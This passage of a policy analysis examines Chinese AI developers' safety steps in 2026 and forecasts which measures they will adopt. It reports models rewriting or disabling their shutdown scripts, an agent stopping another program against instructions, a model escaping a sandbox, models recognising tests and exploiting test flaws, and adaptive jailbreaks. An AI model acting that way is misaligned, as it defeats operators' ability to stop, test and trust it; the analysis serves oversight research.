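The most striking result comes from a shutdown test, in which an agent learns that a script is about to shut it down and has enough access to the computer to edit the script. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra protections around the model) and in 12% with them.

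The testers tried to trick V4 Pro with adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing the prompt in response to the model's defences. These attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails also improved the model's resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The results may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, so the results do not cover a copy retrained to remove its refusals. Under the framework that Concordia published with Zhipu the same month, developers of open models should test such copies.

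V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The other models tested included GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. But Concordia warns that weaker capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use. That seems right, given how far V4 Pro's safety scores fell under jailbreaks.

The assessment came too late to stop the release. DeepSeek puts dates in its models' names, so V4 Pro 0813 probably dates from 13 August, and Concordia published its report on 26 November. By then DeepSeek had released another model, V4.1 Flash. The findings can still influence the next model, and they give businesses a reason not to run V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails.

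### Removing hacking skills

Tencent and Moonshot both tried to make their models worse at hacking. Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). Limiting cybersecurity data would not obviously make a model less helpful in biology, so Tencent may have limited biological data too.

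This approach suits open models, since adding an ability that a model never learned takes more work than removing its refusals. But an attacker can still train the model on the missing material. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming, which developers want their models to do well. Security teams would also lose a model's help in testing their own systems.

Moonshot described its decision in more detail. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that when the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the method included cutting hacking data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the launch post as frank about how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and then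 reduced it. Moonshot offered the model in its apps and API at once but promised the weights only by 4 November. Until then, Maier notes, nobody outside the company could check its figures.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which a measurement changed a product before release. Moonshot measured its model's hacking ability, judged it too high and lowered it, even though the company makes money from selling a capable model. But Moonshot alone decided how much was acceptable. It has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA pledge, so it had not promised to set a limit in advance or to withhold the model if the reduction failed.

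The benefit also depends on which models attackers can already get. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, reports that a joint American and British evaluation found K3 roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier. An attacker could train K3 for hacking instead of the new model. Moonshot's restraint therefore does little about abilities K3 already has, but it could matter more if the company applies it to each new, stronger model.

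### Staged and closed weights

Zhipu had good reason to be careful with GLM-5.3. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, according to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. CAISI rated those abilities about level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and below those of newer American models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

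Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the only reported procedure among the five companies that put testing by outside partners before the release of the weights. If the partners had found that the model could attack important systems, Zhipu could have withheld the weights and continued to offer an API. Before attackers had a copy of the model, defenders could also start fixing the flaws it found.

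Zhipu chose the partners and made the final decision itself, which weakens the arrangement. Because the release went ahead, it does not show how the company would respond to a serious finding. A delay before full publication helps only if someone uses the time to fix problems.

Alibaba withheld the most, but its reasons are the hardest to judge. Thorbecke reports that the company introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed, but she does not name a test that led to that choice. A closed model is easier to monitor and correct, but it is also easier to charge for, so Alibaba would have a reason to keep its best model closed even if it were harmless. This makes the choice weaker evidence of caution than Moonshot's decision to remove an ability.

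### What independent testers found

Researchers have also tested Chinese models on their own initiative. In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI published 34 evaluations of agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one involving blackmail.

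In Fangcun's tests, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time after a warning of imminent shutdown. Concordia found a similar rate for V4 Pro, 40%, though the two groups may have used different scenarios. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. This suggests that the model is usually trying to finish its task and does not have a strong drive to survive. The researchers similarly write that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

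The drop to 2% is encouraging because a business can easily add one sentence to an agent's instructions. But V4.1 Flash did not always follow such instructions. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Small failure rates also matter because the model is widely used. It was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, and it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there (tokens are the units of text that models read and write).

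A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for early signs of the same problem. According to Thorbecke, it found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and were measurable. This is compatible with Concordia's more reassuring finding that V4 Pro has limited ability to copy or improve itself, because a model can have some of the skills or tendencies needed to escape human control without being able to combine them. The study is more useful as a baseline for later models than as evidence that today's models are about to escape.

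Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could be due to the new version.

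In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. CAICT anonymises most of its results, which makes companies more willing to take part but gives customers no way to avoid the worst models.

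*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the most recent outside rating of the companies themselves. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products and having some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. The index came out in July, so it does not reflect the steps taken in the autumn. Vague limits are not only a Chinese problem, since the reviewers also told Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

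### Models that recognise a test

The models often seem to know they are being tested, which weakens all the results on shutdown and deception. In June 2026, the laboratory Neo Research reported that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). In one case, V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

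Fangcun and Concordia both warn about this in their results. Concordia saw it often in its shutdown benchmark and in the Agentic-Misalignment benchmark, and advises care in interpreting both. Concordia also found that V4 Pro tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, though few shortcuts actually existed.

This could bias the figures in either direction. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, so the real rate of shutdown resistance would be higher than 40%. It may also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle and rewrite a script that it would leave alone on a customer's server. The difference between 40% and 12% is still useful evidence that guardrails help, but neither number reliably estimates how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

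### The companies missing from the list

No comparable test or release decision is publicly known for the other four companies in SemiAnalysis's count: Baidu, ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the department has delayed or changed a model. Any of the four may be doing more in private.

Signing a pledge does not explain which companies acted. Four of the five that acted had signed the AIIA pledge, but so had three of the four that did not, counting ByteDance's cloud business. Of those four, MiniMax had promised the most, since it also signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot signed no pledge but weakened its own model, while StepFun neither signed the AIIA pledge nor acted.

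## How much of this the doctrine explains

Five of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count took visible safety steps in autumn 2026 and four did not, though all nine are subject to the same party, ministries and standards. A doctrine that applies equally to all of them cannot explain that difference by itself, although officials may press some companies harder than others. Chinese companies may also be copying foreign safety practice, protecting their business, responding to Chinese scientists, or avoiding punishment over political content.

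These explanations overlap, since an executive might copy OpenAI in order to win customers. They still lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When safety steps should come | How companies should describe them | Which companies should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party doctrine | After speeches, plans and standards | In party phrases | All of them, or those closest to the state |
| Foreign practice | After foreign releases and incidents | As system cards, red-teaming, thresholds | Those competing with American labs |
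| Commercial interest | When customers or costs change | As reliability and trust | Depends on how each one earns money |
| Chinese scientists | After research papers and expert meetings | As loss of control and catastrophic misuse | Those with university ties |
| Fear over content | Before filing | As removal of illegal content | Every company with a public chatbot in China |

### What came first in 2026

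Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July is a fair test of whether companies react to the leadership's words, because it was public and stressed that AI should stay under human control. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before. The company uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. So the speech did not make Moonshot delay a release that it could never reverse.

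In August, Moonshot's K3 got around a sandbox at the British government's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot did not reduce its models' hacking ability until the next one, in October. This order of events suggests that foreign test results mattered more to Moonshot than Xi's speech did, but does not prove it, because the state security minister's essay and version 3.0 of TC260's framework also came out before October.

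Alibaba reacted to the speech much faster, but by moving toward openness. It had kept Qwen-3.7 closed, and two days after Xi spoke it said that Qwen-3.8 would be open. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, gives Xi's call for openness as the likely reason. This is the closest match in 2026 between a leader's phrase and a company's decision, but the decision was not about safety. Alibaba may also have decided before the speech and chosen the week of the Shanghai conference for the announcement.

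The timing of Tencent's decision is harder to establish. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) ("Chinese tech giants 'disarm' AI") adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. If Tencent excluded this material from the start of training, it decided to do so before the Hy4 preview of 28 August, and therefore before the September documents. If it filtered only the later training, it could have been responding to those documents. It could also have been responding to an incident it disclosed in October, in which agents it used to test other companies' models unexpectedly searched Alibaba's map service.

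Foreign events influenced Chinese officials as well as companies. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and limited it to selected American organisations because of its abilities. By early July, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that recent incidents and jumps in ability had made AI a higher priority for Beijing. If the same event worried officials and engineers at the same time, dates alone cannot show whether officials passed their worry on to engineers.

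### What the companies copied

Over about ten weeks, Tencent described itself differently to different audiences. In August, it introduced the Hy4 preview as a tool for coding, office work and scientific research. On 15 September, its vice-president Zhu Dianjun spoke at an AI safety forum during the state's Cybersecurity Week. *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重* ("Tencent's Zhu Dianjun: the stronger the model, the heavier the safety responsibility"; Zhao, 2026) quotes him promising to 以安全促创新 ("promote innovation through safety"). He described isolated training areas, firewalls and access controls for agents, several of which Tencent sells. In November, Tencent promised system cards and stressed cybersecurity and biological safety.

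The party's style was therefore strongest in the speech about ordinary corporate security. The measures closest to frontier safety were described in terms that American labs use. This suggests that imitation explains those measures better than doctrine does, although an English-language press release would use foreign terms in any case.

Researchers have copied tools as well as terms. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, software from the British institute, to test leading models in 2025. Scientific publishing has also led to disclosures that Chinese safety rules did not. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* relies partly on the supplement to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* for details of the company's training data.

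Chinese companies have copied only some foreign safety practices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, finds that leading foreign developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Chinese companies have adopted testing, reporting and staged access, but the pledge that most of them signed has no such conditions.

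The pressure to catch up with the leading companies may be enough to explain this gap at the Chinese companies, without a doctrine shaped by fear of stagnation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put two American companies, Meta and xAI, in the same lower group as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It found major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks across the group, even though Meta and xAI have no party doctrine to follow.

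### Customers, chips and open weights

Commercial interest best explains why so many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, a practice that limits the safety measures they can use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese labs rushed to catch up after the American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many by building on Meta's open models.

The shortage of computing power has continued. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. It takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In 2025, the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion combined. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company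 with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware.

Openness also helps Chinese companies sell abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous DeepSeek-R1 had become. He added that Zhipu could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API".

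Companies with other ways to earn money behave differently, as this explanation predicts. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from the API. Moonshot staff told The Strategist's contributor that researchers there favoured open release while marketers preferred closed models. Tencent fits less well, since it has a large cloud business and still published Hy4.

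Whether a company publishes its model's weights also predicts which kind of safety measure it uses. A company loses control of its weights once it publishes them, so it has to act before release. Tencent and Moonshot limited what their models learned about hacking, and Zhipu let partners test GLM-5.3 before releasing it. Alibaba, which kept its strongest model closed, could rely on guardrails. Doctrine does not predict these differences, because all four companies work under the same doctrine.

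The shortage of chips probably holds back safety work too. Long tests of agents use the same hardware as training models and serving customers, and a company that believes it is two years behind will be reluctant to lose a month. But money and chips can't be the whole explanation. Baidu and ByteDance are far richer than Moonshot, yet Moonshot is the one that publicly weakened a model.

Moonshot may have had its own commercial motive for the decision. By July, politicians and officials in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin. A company that depends on foreign users could reasonably give up some of its model's hacking ability to avoid being used to justify a ban.

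### What companies fear punishment for

If fear over political content drove safety work, companies would concentrate on what the CAC tests. CAISI's results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 partly fit this prediction. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with, and they did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. The filing standard includes no test for either danger, and TC260's warnings about biological weapons are only guidance.

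The same evaluation contains evidence against this explanation. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open models, although the filing tests don't cover jailbreaks. Business customers have good reason to care about both kinds of attack.

Disclosure is a clearer example of the limits of a recommendation. In December 2024, signatories of the domestic pledge promised to disclose their models' risks, and a ministry's research academy follows up on the pledge. Yet few models have launched with published safety results, according to China Economic Review's figures. Chinese companies meet the state's demands much more reliably when an official can refuse them a filing number.

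Fear of punishment is therefore only partly a competing explanation, because doctrine shapes what officials inspect, which in turn shapes what companies do. The holistic national security concept puts political security first, which helps explain why officials chose to enforce content rules and left dangerous capabilities to voluntary texts.

This fear explains little about how Beijing treats published weights. Webster doubts that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them, though observers often assume it will. Running the most capable models can take millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach large numbers of Chinese people would still have to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor users.

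### What scientists have changed

Chinese scientists have clearly influenced the country's safety documents. CnAISDA's leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This goes well beyond anything in the pledge that companies signed about seven weeks earlier.

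Their influence on companies is harder to see. Zhipu is the strongest case for it. Its co-founder Tang Jie is a computer science professor at Tsinghua, where CnAISDA has its address. Zhipu also co-wrote a risk framework for open models and was careful with GLM-5.3. But the weak biology safeguards of GLM-5.2 suggest that these ties had little effect on the company's products by mid-2026.

The explanations are also hard to separate in Tang's case. In a May 2025 *People's Daily* article on how the AI industry should apply Xi Jinping Thought, he called open and closed models "two legs" that together help the ecosystem develop and safeguard national security. Tang was a scientist and an executive, and he used the party's formula to defend a choice his company also had commercial reasons to make.

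Scientists probably have the most influence by preparing methods before companies want them. Concordia AI already had a framework and the staff to apply it when DeepSeek decided to pay for an outside assessment, though this does not explain DeepSeek's decision.

### Is official concern about loss of control sincere?

Sceptics think that official safety language mainly protects the party's control. Their best evidence is that officials have numerical tests for political content but none for loss of control. The state security minister also left loss of control out of his list of six AI risks. Webster cites Matt Sheehan's observation that "control" in Xi's speech means more than preventing AI from going rogue. An official who asks for controllable AI may want a model that complies with censorship rules or does not depend on foreign suppliers. Webster also points out that Beijing could have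 stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but allowed all three.

The best evidence on the other side is the growing detail of official texts, which goes beyond what a regulator would need just to keep chatbots obedient. In 2024 TC260 warned of AI that might copy itself and seek power, and in 2025 it added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website then discussed threats to human survival and an AI "breaking loose". In guidelines on agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

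These texts are good evidence that technical officials are worried, but they require little sacrifice from the leadership. A decision to give up a valuable model because people might lose control of it would be a stronger sign. The commerce ministry's meetings with companies are not clearly a step in that direction, because officials there also discussed making the leakage or theft of AI technology a national security offence. They seem to have been at least as concerned about losing valuable technology as about releasing something dangerous.

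Tse's description of official thinking fits both sets of evidence better than either extreme. He told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and manageable through regulation. Officials who think this way would write rules for agents and plan for emergencies while still letting companies publish powerful models. They would be badly wrong if advanced AI turned out to be much harder to control than those earlier technologies.

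The party prizes control, so it has its own reason to fear AI that nobody can control. It can promote, threaten or imprison people, but none of that works on a rogue agent. AFP reports that a small team of programmers in California used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading attack, that could have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. More than a billion people use WeChat every month, so an agent that did the same without instructions would threaten what the doctrine calls political security. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, thinks agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among the government's concerns.

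The party's concern can therefore be real even if the sceptics are right about its motive. But the motive affects which remedies officials choose. If they worry mainly about who holds the technology, they may ask for access to models and tighter protection of secrets before they check whether a model resists shutdown. Secrecy can also make the danger worse. Xu notes that safety problems in China don't go to court or become widely known, so officials and engineers elsewhere in the country may learn less from each failure.

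### What the doctrine requires, permits and rules out

The doctrine comes closest to requiring safety work where political security is at stake. No company can offer the Chinese public a chatbot that ignores the rules on political content, whatever its customers want. The doctrine also makes it very hard for Chinese companies to take some positions, such as publicly endorsing the American proposal to slow down, which the foreign ministry dismissed as fear-mongering.

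The doctrine permits most of the safety steps of autumn 2026 but does not require them. Companies announced that they had removed hacking skills from their models, paid outside testers or delayed publishing weights, and they probably would not have done so if they had expected officials to object. The doctrine also leaves companies free to choose whether to release their models openly. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference praised open source but asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices". That wording allows ByteDance to keep Doubao closed and Moonshot to publish Kimi.

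In other cases the doctrine seems to have supplied only the wording. Tencent would probably have sold the same firewalls without Zhu's slogan about safety and innovation, and Tang's phrase "two legs" described a mix of open and closed models that already existed.

The debate over open weights shows that the doctrine alone determines little about policy. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights serve Beijing's idea of security because government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access. At a court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing also cited national security, but proposed that China should in principle not open-source the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Officials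 could accept any of these positions and still say they were coordinating development and security.

Choosing between them requires judging how dangerous the models are. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing weights changes little for now, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. Both reasons weaken as hardware gets cheaper and Chinese models improve.

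## Which safety measures Chinese developers are likely to adopt

Chinese officials can defend almost any policy on open weights as coordinating development and security, so the doctrine alone is a poor guide to what companies will do. A better guide is whether a safety measure guards against something the state already counts as a security threat, how much it slows the development or adoption of AI, and whether a Chinese authority can check that a company is following it.

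This scheme is the author's inference, and no Chinese official or company has described deciding this way. The author drew it up after seeing what companies did in autumn 2026, so its fit with those steps is not evidence for it, and only later events can test it.

### Three questions and ten measures

The threat a safety measure addresses matters because officials already have staff and penalties for the threats they recognise. Hacking, for example, concerns both the CAC and the state security ministry. Loss of control appears in Xi's speech and TC260's framework, but companies do not have to pass any official test for it.

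A safety measure can take up a developer's time, reduce a model's abilities or drive away customers. If it keeps agents off the market, it also makes the adoption targets in the State Council's AI Plus opinions harder to meet, but a measure that persuades a cautious hospital to buy an agent helps officials meet them.

Whether officials check a safety measure probably affects its adoption more than how much work it takes. Chinese companies run slow content tests, which officials check, but rarely publish safety results, even though publishing them would take much less work.

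In the table, "likelihood" means the chance that most of the nine leading developers in SemiAnalysis's count will apply the measure to their most capable models by the end of 2027. For staged release, the likelihood covers only the companies that publish weights. The percentages are rough judgements, and the three middle columns give the reasons.

| Measure | Existing threat? | Cost to development | Can officials check it? | Likelihood | What would prove this wrong |
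| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content testing | Yes, political security | Moderate | Yes, through filing | Over 95% | The CAC lets major public chatbots launch without it |
| Limits on cyber and biological abilities | Cyber yes; biology mainly in guidance | Low to moderate | Partly, with benchmarks | 75% for cyber, 50% for biology | Tencent and Moonshot drop their cyber limits; nearly all companies, or none, limit biology |
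| Permission controls for agents | Yes, leaks and hijacking | Low; may help sales | Yes, from settings and logs | 90% | Leading agents still get full access to users' files by default |
| Incident reporting to officials | Yes, for leaks and attacks | Low | Partly; companies can hide incidents | 75% | Developers conceal serious incidents and officials do not punish them |
| Outside evaluation | Depends on the test | Low to moderate | Yes, if they see the results | 45% | Nearly all nine companies commission one, or none does so again |
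| System cards | Only indirectly | Low | They can see a card, but not what it omits | 60% | Tencent's next flagship has no card and no rival publishes one |
| Staged release of weights | Yes, the spread of hacking tools | Low, usually weeks | Yes, from release dates | 65% | Companies publish their strongest weights on launch day |
| Published capability thresholds | Partly | Low at first, possibly high later | Not without new tests | 20% | Most of the nine publish limits that outsiders can test |
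| Controls on internal use | Theft yes; loss of control barely | Moderate to high | Hardly | 25%, apart from protection against theft | Most companies describe tests a model must pass before staff use it |
| Binding promise to pause | Barely | Very high | Not at present | Under 5% | A leading company names a result at which it will stop, and lets an outsider confirm it |

### Agents and incidents

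Of the safety measures not already required, companies are most likely to adopt permission controls. The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 shows why. OpenClaw, an open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster" in China, soon had users across Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning that attackers could take it over.

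The AIIA then told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and shut down anything dangerous. These warnings were mainly about where people ran the agent and how they supervised it. A bank can follow such advice and still use agents, and its regulator can inspect the settings.

Incident reporting also has a basis in existing practice. The National Emergency Response Plan, issued by the party's Central Committee and the State Council in February 2025, requires any organisation involved in an emergency to report it truthfully to the local authorities. Officials must immediately pass on news of any event that could become serious, whatever its current grade. Data leaks and cyberattacks fit easily into this system.

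Companies have less reason to report near misses. If an agent disabled its own shutdown script during an internal test and an engineer stopped it in time, nobody outside the company would notice. The company would gain little from telling officials, although other developers might learn a lot from the case. The 75% in the table therefore applies mostly to incidents that have already harmed someone or exposed data.

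### Evaluations, system cards and staged release

The state requires neither system cards nor outside evaluation of frontier risks, so whether developers adopt them depends on customers, competitors and the companies' own staff. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. System cards are more likely to spread than outside evaluations because the company decides what goes into a system card. An outside evaluator may find something the company would rather not publish, and the tests can take weeks.

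The case for staged release came up at the Wuzhen summit on 3 November 2026. *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* ("From 'fastening the seat belt' to 'putting people first'"; Sun, 2026) reports that Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, listed familiar dangers of open weights there, including that a developer cannot recall the weights and that others may bypass their safeguards.

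These are good reasons for testing a model before publishing it. But Liu also said that restricting openness could not solve the problem without laws and technical standards. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the same summit that only open source could make AI widely available. Staged release suits a company that holds all these views, since it can test a model for a few weeks and still publish the weights.

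Safeguards for internal use are harder to predict because they must address both theft of model weights and harmful actions by a company's own AI agents. Companies and officials already want to stop competitors and spies from stealing weights. Companies have less reason to limit what their agents may do in research, because such limits slow the work they most want to speed up, and China's generative AI rules exempt models that the public cannot use.

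### Limits on cyber abilities

Chinese officials regard AI-assisted hacking as a security threat. The state security minister listed it second among AI risks, and TC260 gives it a separate section in version 3.0 of the safety framework. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by instructing a model in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail structurally. It also describes an agent that attacks a system on its own initiative to finish a legitimate task. TC260 thinks this could, in severe cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning.

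A developer can limit a model's help with cyberattacks by leaving exploit code out of the training data, training the model to refuse requests for attacks, or blocking such requests with a filter. These measures moderately reduce the model's abilities. Filters reduce them least but do not protect published weights. Leaving out exploit code lasts longer but may make the model less useful for defensive work.

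Officials could check such limits reasonably well. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT reported in November 2025 on tests of fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get complete attack code from a model. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, because skilled hackers gain less from such help. The CAC could add a similar test to the filing process, but the filing would not cover copies that other people had altered.

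The remarks at Wuzhen suggest the practice has already spread beyond Tencent and Moonshot. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, argued that closed models also carry safety risks, but accepted that open release could increase them. According to Sun's report, Gao said colleagues were addressing this by analysing models and limiting some abilities of open ones. Gao did not say which abilities, so the remarks only weakly support the forecast on hacking.

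A government that fears foreign hackers also wants strong tools of its own, for defence and perhaps for espionage, so officials may not want Chinese models to be bad at hacking in general. Developers will probably limit the hacking abilities of their public models and keep a more capable version for themselves or selected partners. Anthropic similarly restricted access to Claude Mythos to chosen American organisations. Such limits would reduce casual misuse, but the most dangerous abilities would still exist inside the companies.

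A company could also announce limits that do very little. If a model's scores on hacking tests keep rising as fast as its scores on ordinary programming, the 75% forecast will be only technically correct.

The figure for biology is lower, although limits on biological help would probably cost developers less, since few customers need help with dangerous pathogens. The state security minister's list does not include biological weapons, and the warnings about them are in voluntary guidance. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is also harder to test than its ability to help with cyberattacks. An evaluator can run attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes people, equipment and a safe substitute for the pathogen.

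### A binding promise to pause

A promise to pause binds a company only if the company specifies which test result would trigger the pause and which work would stop, and lets an outsider confirm both. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have promised to hold back a model in extreme cases but have published no thresholds, so the promise does not yet bind them in practice.

A promise to pause training would mainly guard against loss of control and catastrophic misuse. To justify a pause, a company could cite Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, but no official has said that this might require stopping training. The company could cite the state security minister's list only to justify a pause over hacking.

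The main obstacle to a pause is how much a company could lose. Most of the other measures in the table require a company to spend weeks or some money, or to give up part of an ability, whereas a pause could make it miss a whole generation of models. Chinese companies already believe that a shortage of chips has put them behind. Officials who accept the white paper's claim that not developing is the greatest insecurity would see a long pause as a security risk.

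Officials would also struggle to check whether a company had stopped training a model. They would have to know what the company was training, which the filing process does not cover. The operators of its data centres might be able to help. Zhang and colleagues want providers of computing power to monitor their clusters for signs that an AI is copying itself, and similar access could show whether a large training run had stopped.

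Some developers outside China are also reluctant to pause. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and had committed to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing collective action problems. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and one of them may build the dangerous model anyway. METR's policy director called the change a sign that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and feared that without clear yes-or-no thresholds the danger could grow gradually without anyone reacting.

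Anthropic, which had made one of the industry's most detailed safety promises, dropped its promise to pause largely because of competition, and a Chinese company would have much the same reason never to make one. Competition is therefore enough to explain why Chinese companies do not promise to pause, although the doctrine gives them another reason. The same reasoning can also lead a company to seek a joint slowdown, as Anthropic's chief executive did in September 2026.

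Chinese and foreign developers differ more clearly in whether they publish thresholds. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had. However, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had broken their promise to publish such a policy, and five of those eight were not Chinese.

If Chinese developers do pause, it will more likely be on government orders. The National Emergency Response Plan lets officials suspend business, work and production after issuing a warning, where necessary and lawful. Under the plan, officials should also raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous extreme events. Its drafters were probably thinking of floods and epidemics, and it is unclear whether these powers would cover a private company's training run.

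An official order would solve the problem of competition within China, because every company could receive the same one, but it would not solve the problem between countries. It would also depend on officials recognising the danger in time, whereas a promise made in advance is meant to settle what to do before anyone has a valuable model to lose.

### Using the emergency-response system

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators bring thresholds into Chinese rules without a new AI law, by using the country's emergency management system, which already covers earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. The Emergency Response Law, which the national legislature revised in June 2024, has separate chapters on prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

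They would add frontier safety policies to this system. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous levels of ability in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches them.

| Phase | What would happen with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Prevention | The developer sets thresholds and plans a safeguard for each |
| Monitoring | It tests models regularly and watches for suspicious requests |
| Response | It restricts public and internal access; computing providers can cut off hardware |
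| Recovery | It investigates without assigning blame and updates the policy |

Most of what is new belongs to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare the tests to the China Earthquake Administration's early-warning instruments. The comparison is helpful, but it makes AI testing seem more reliable than it is. A seismometer measures an earthquake that has already begun, while AI tests have to anticipate harm, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

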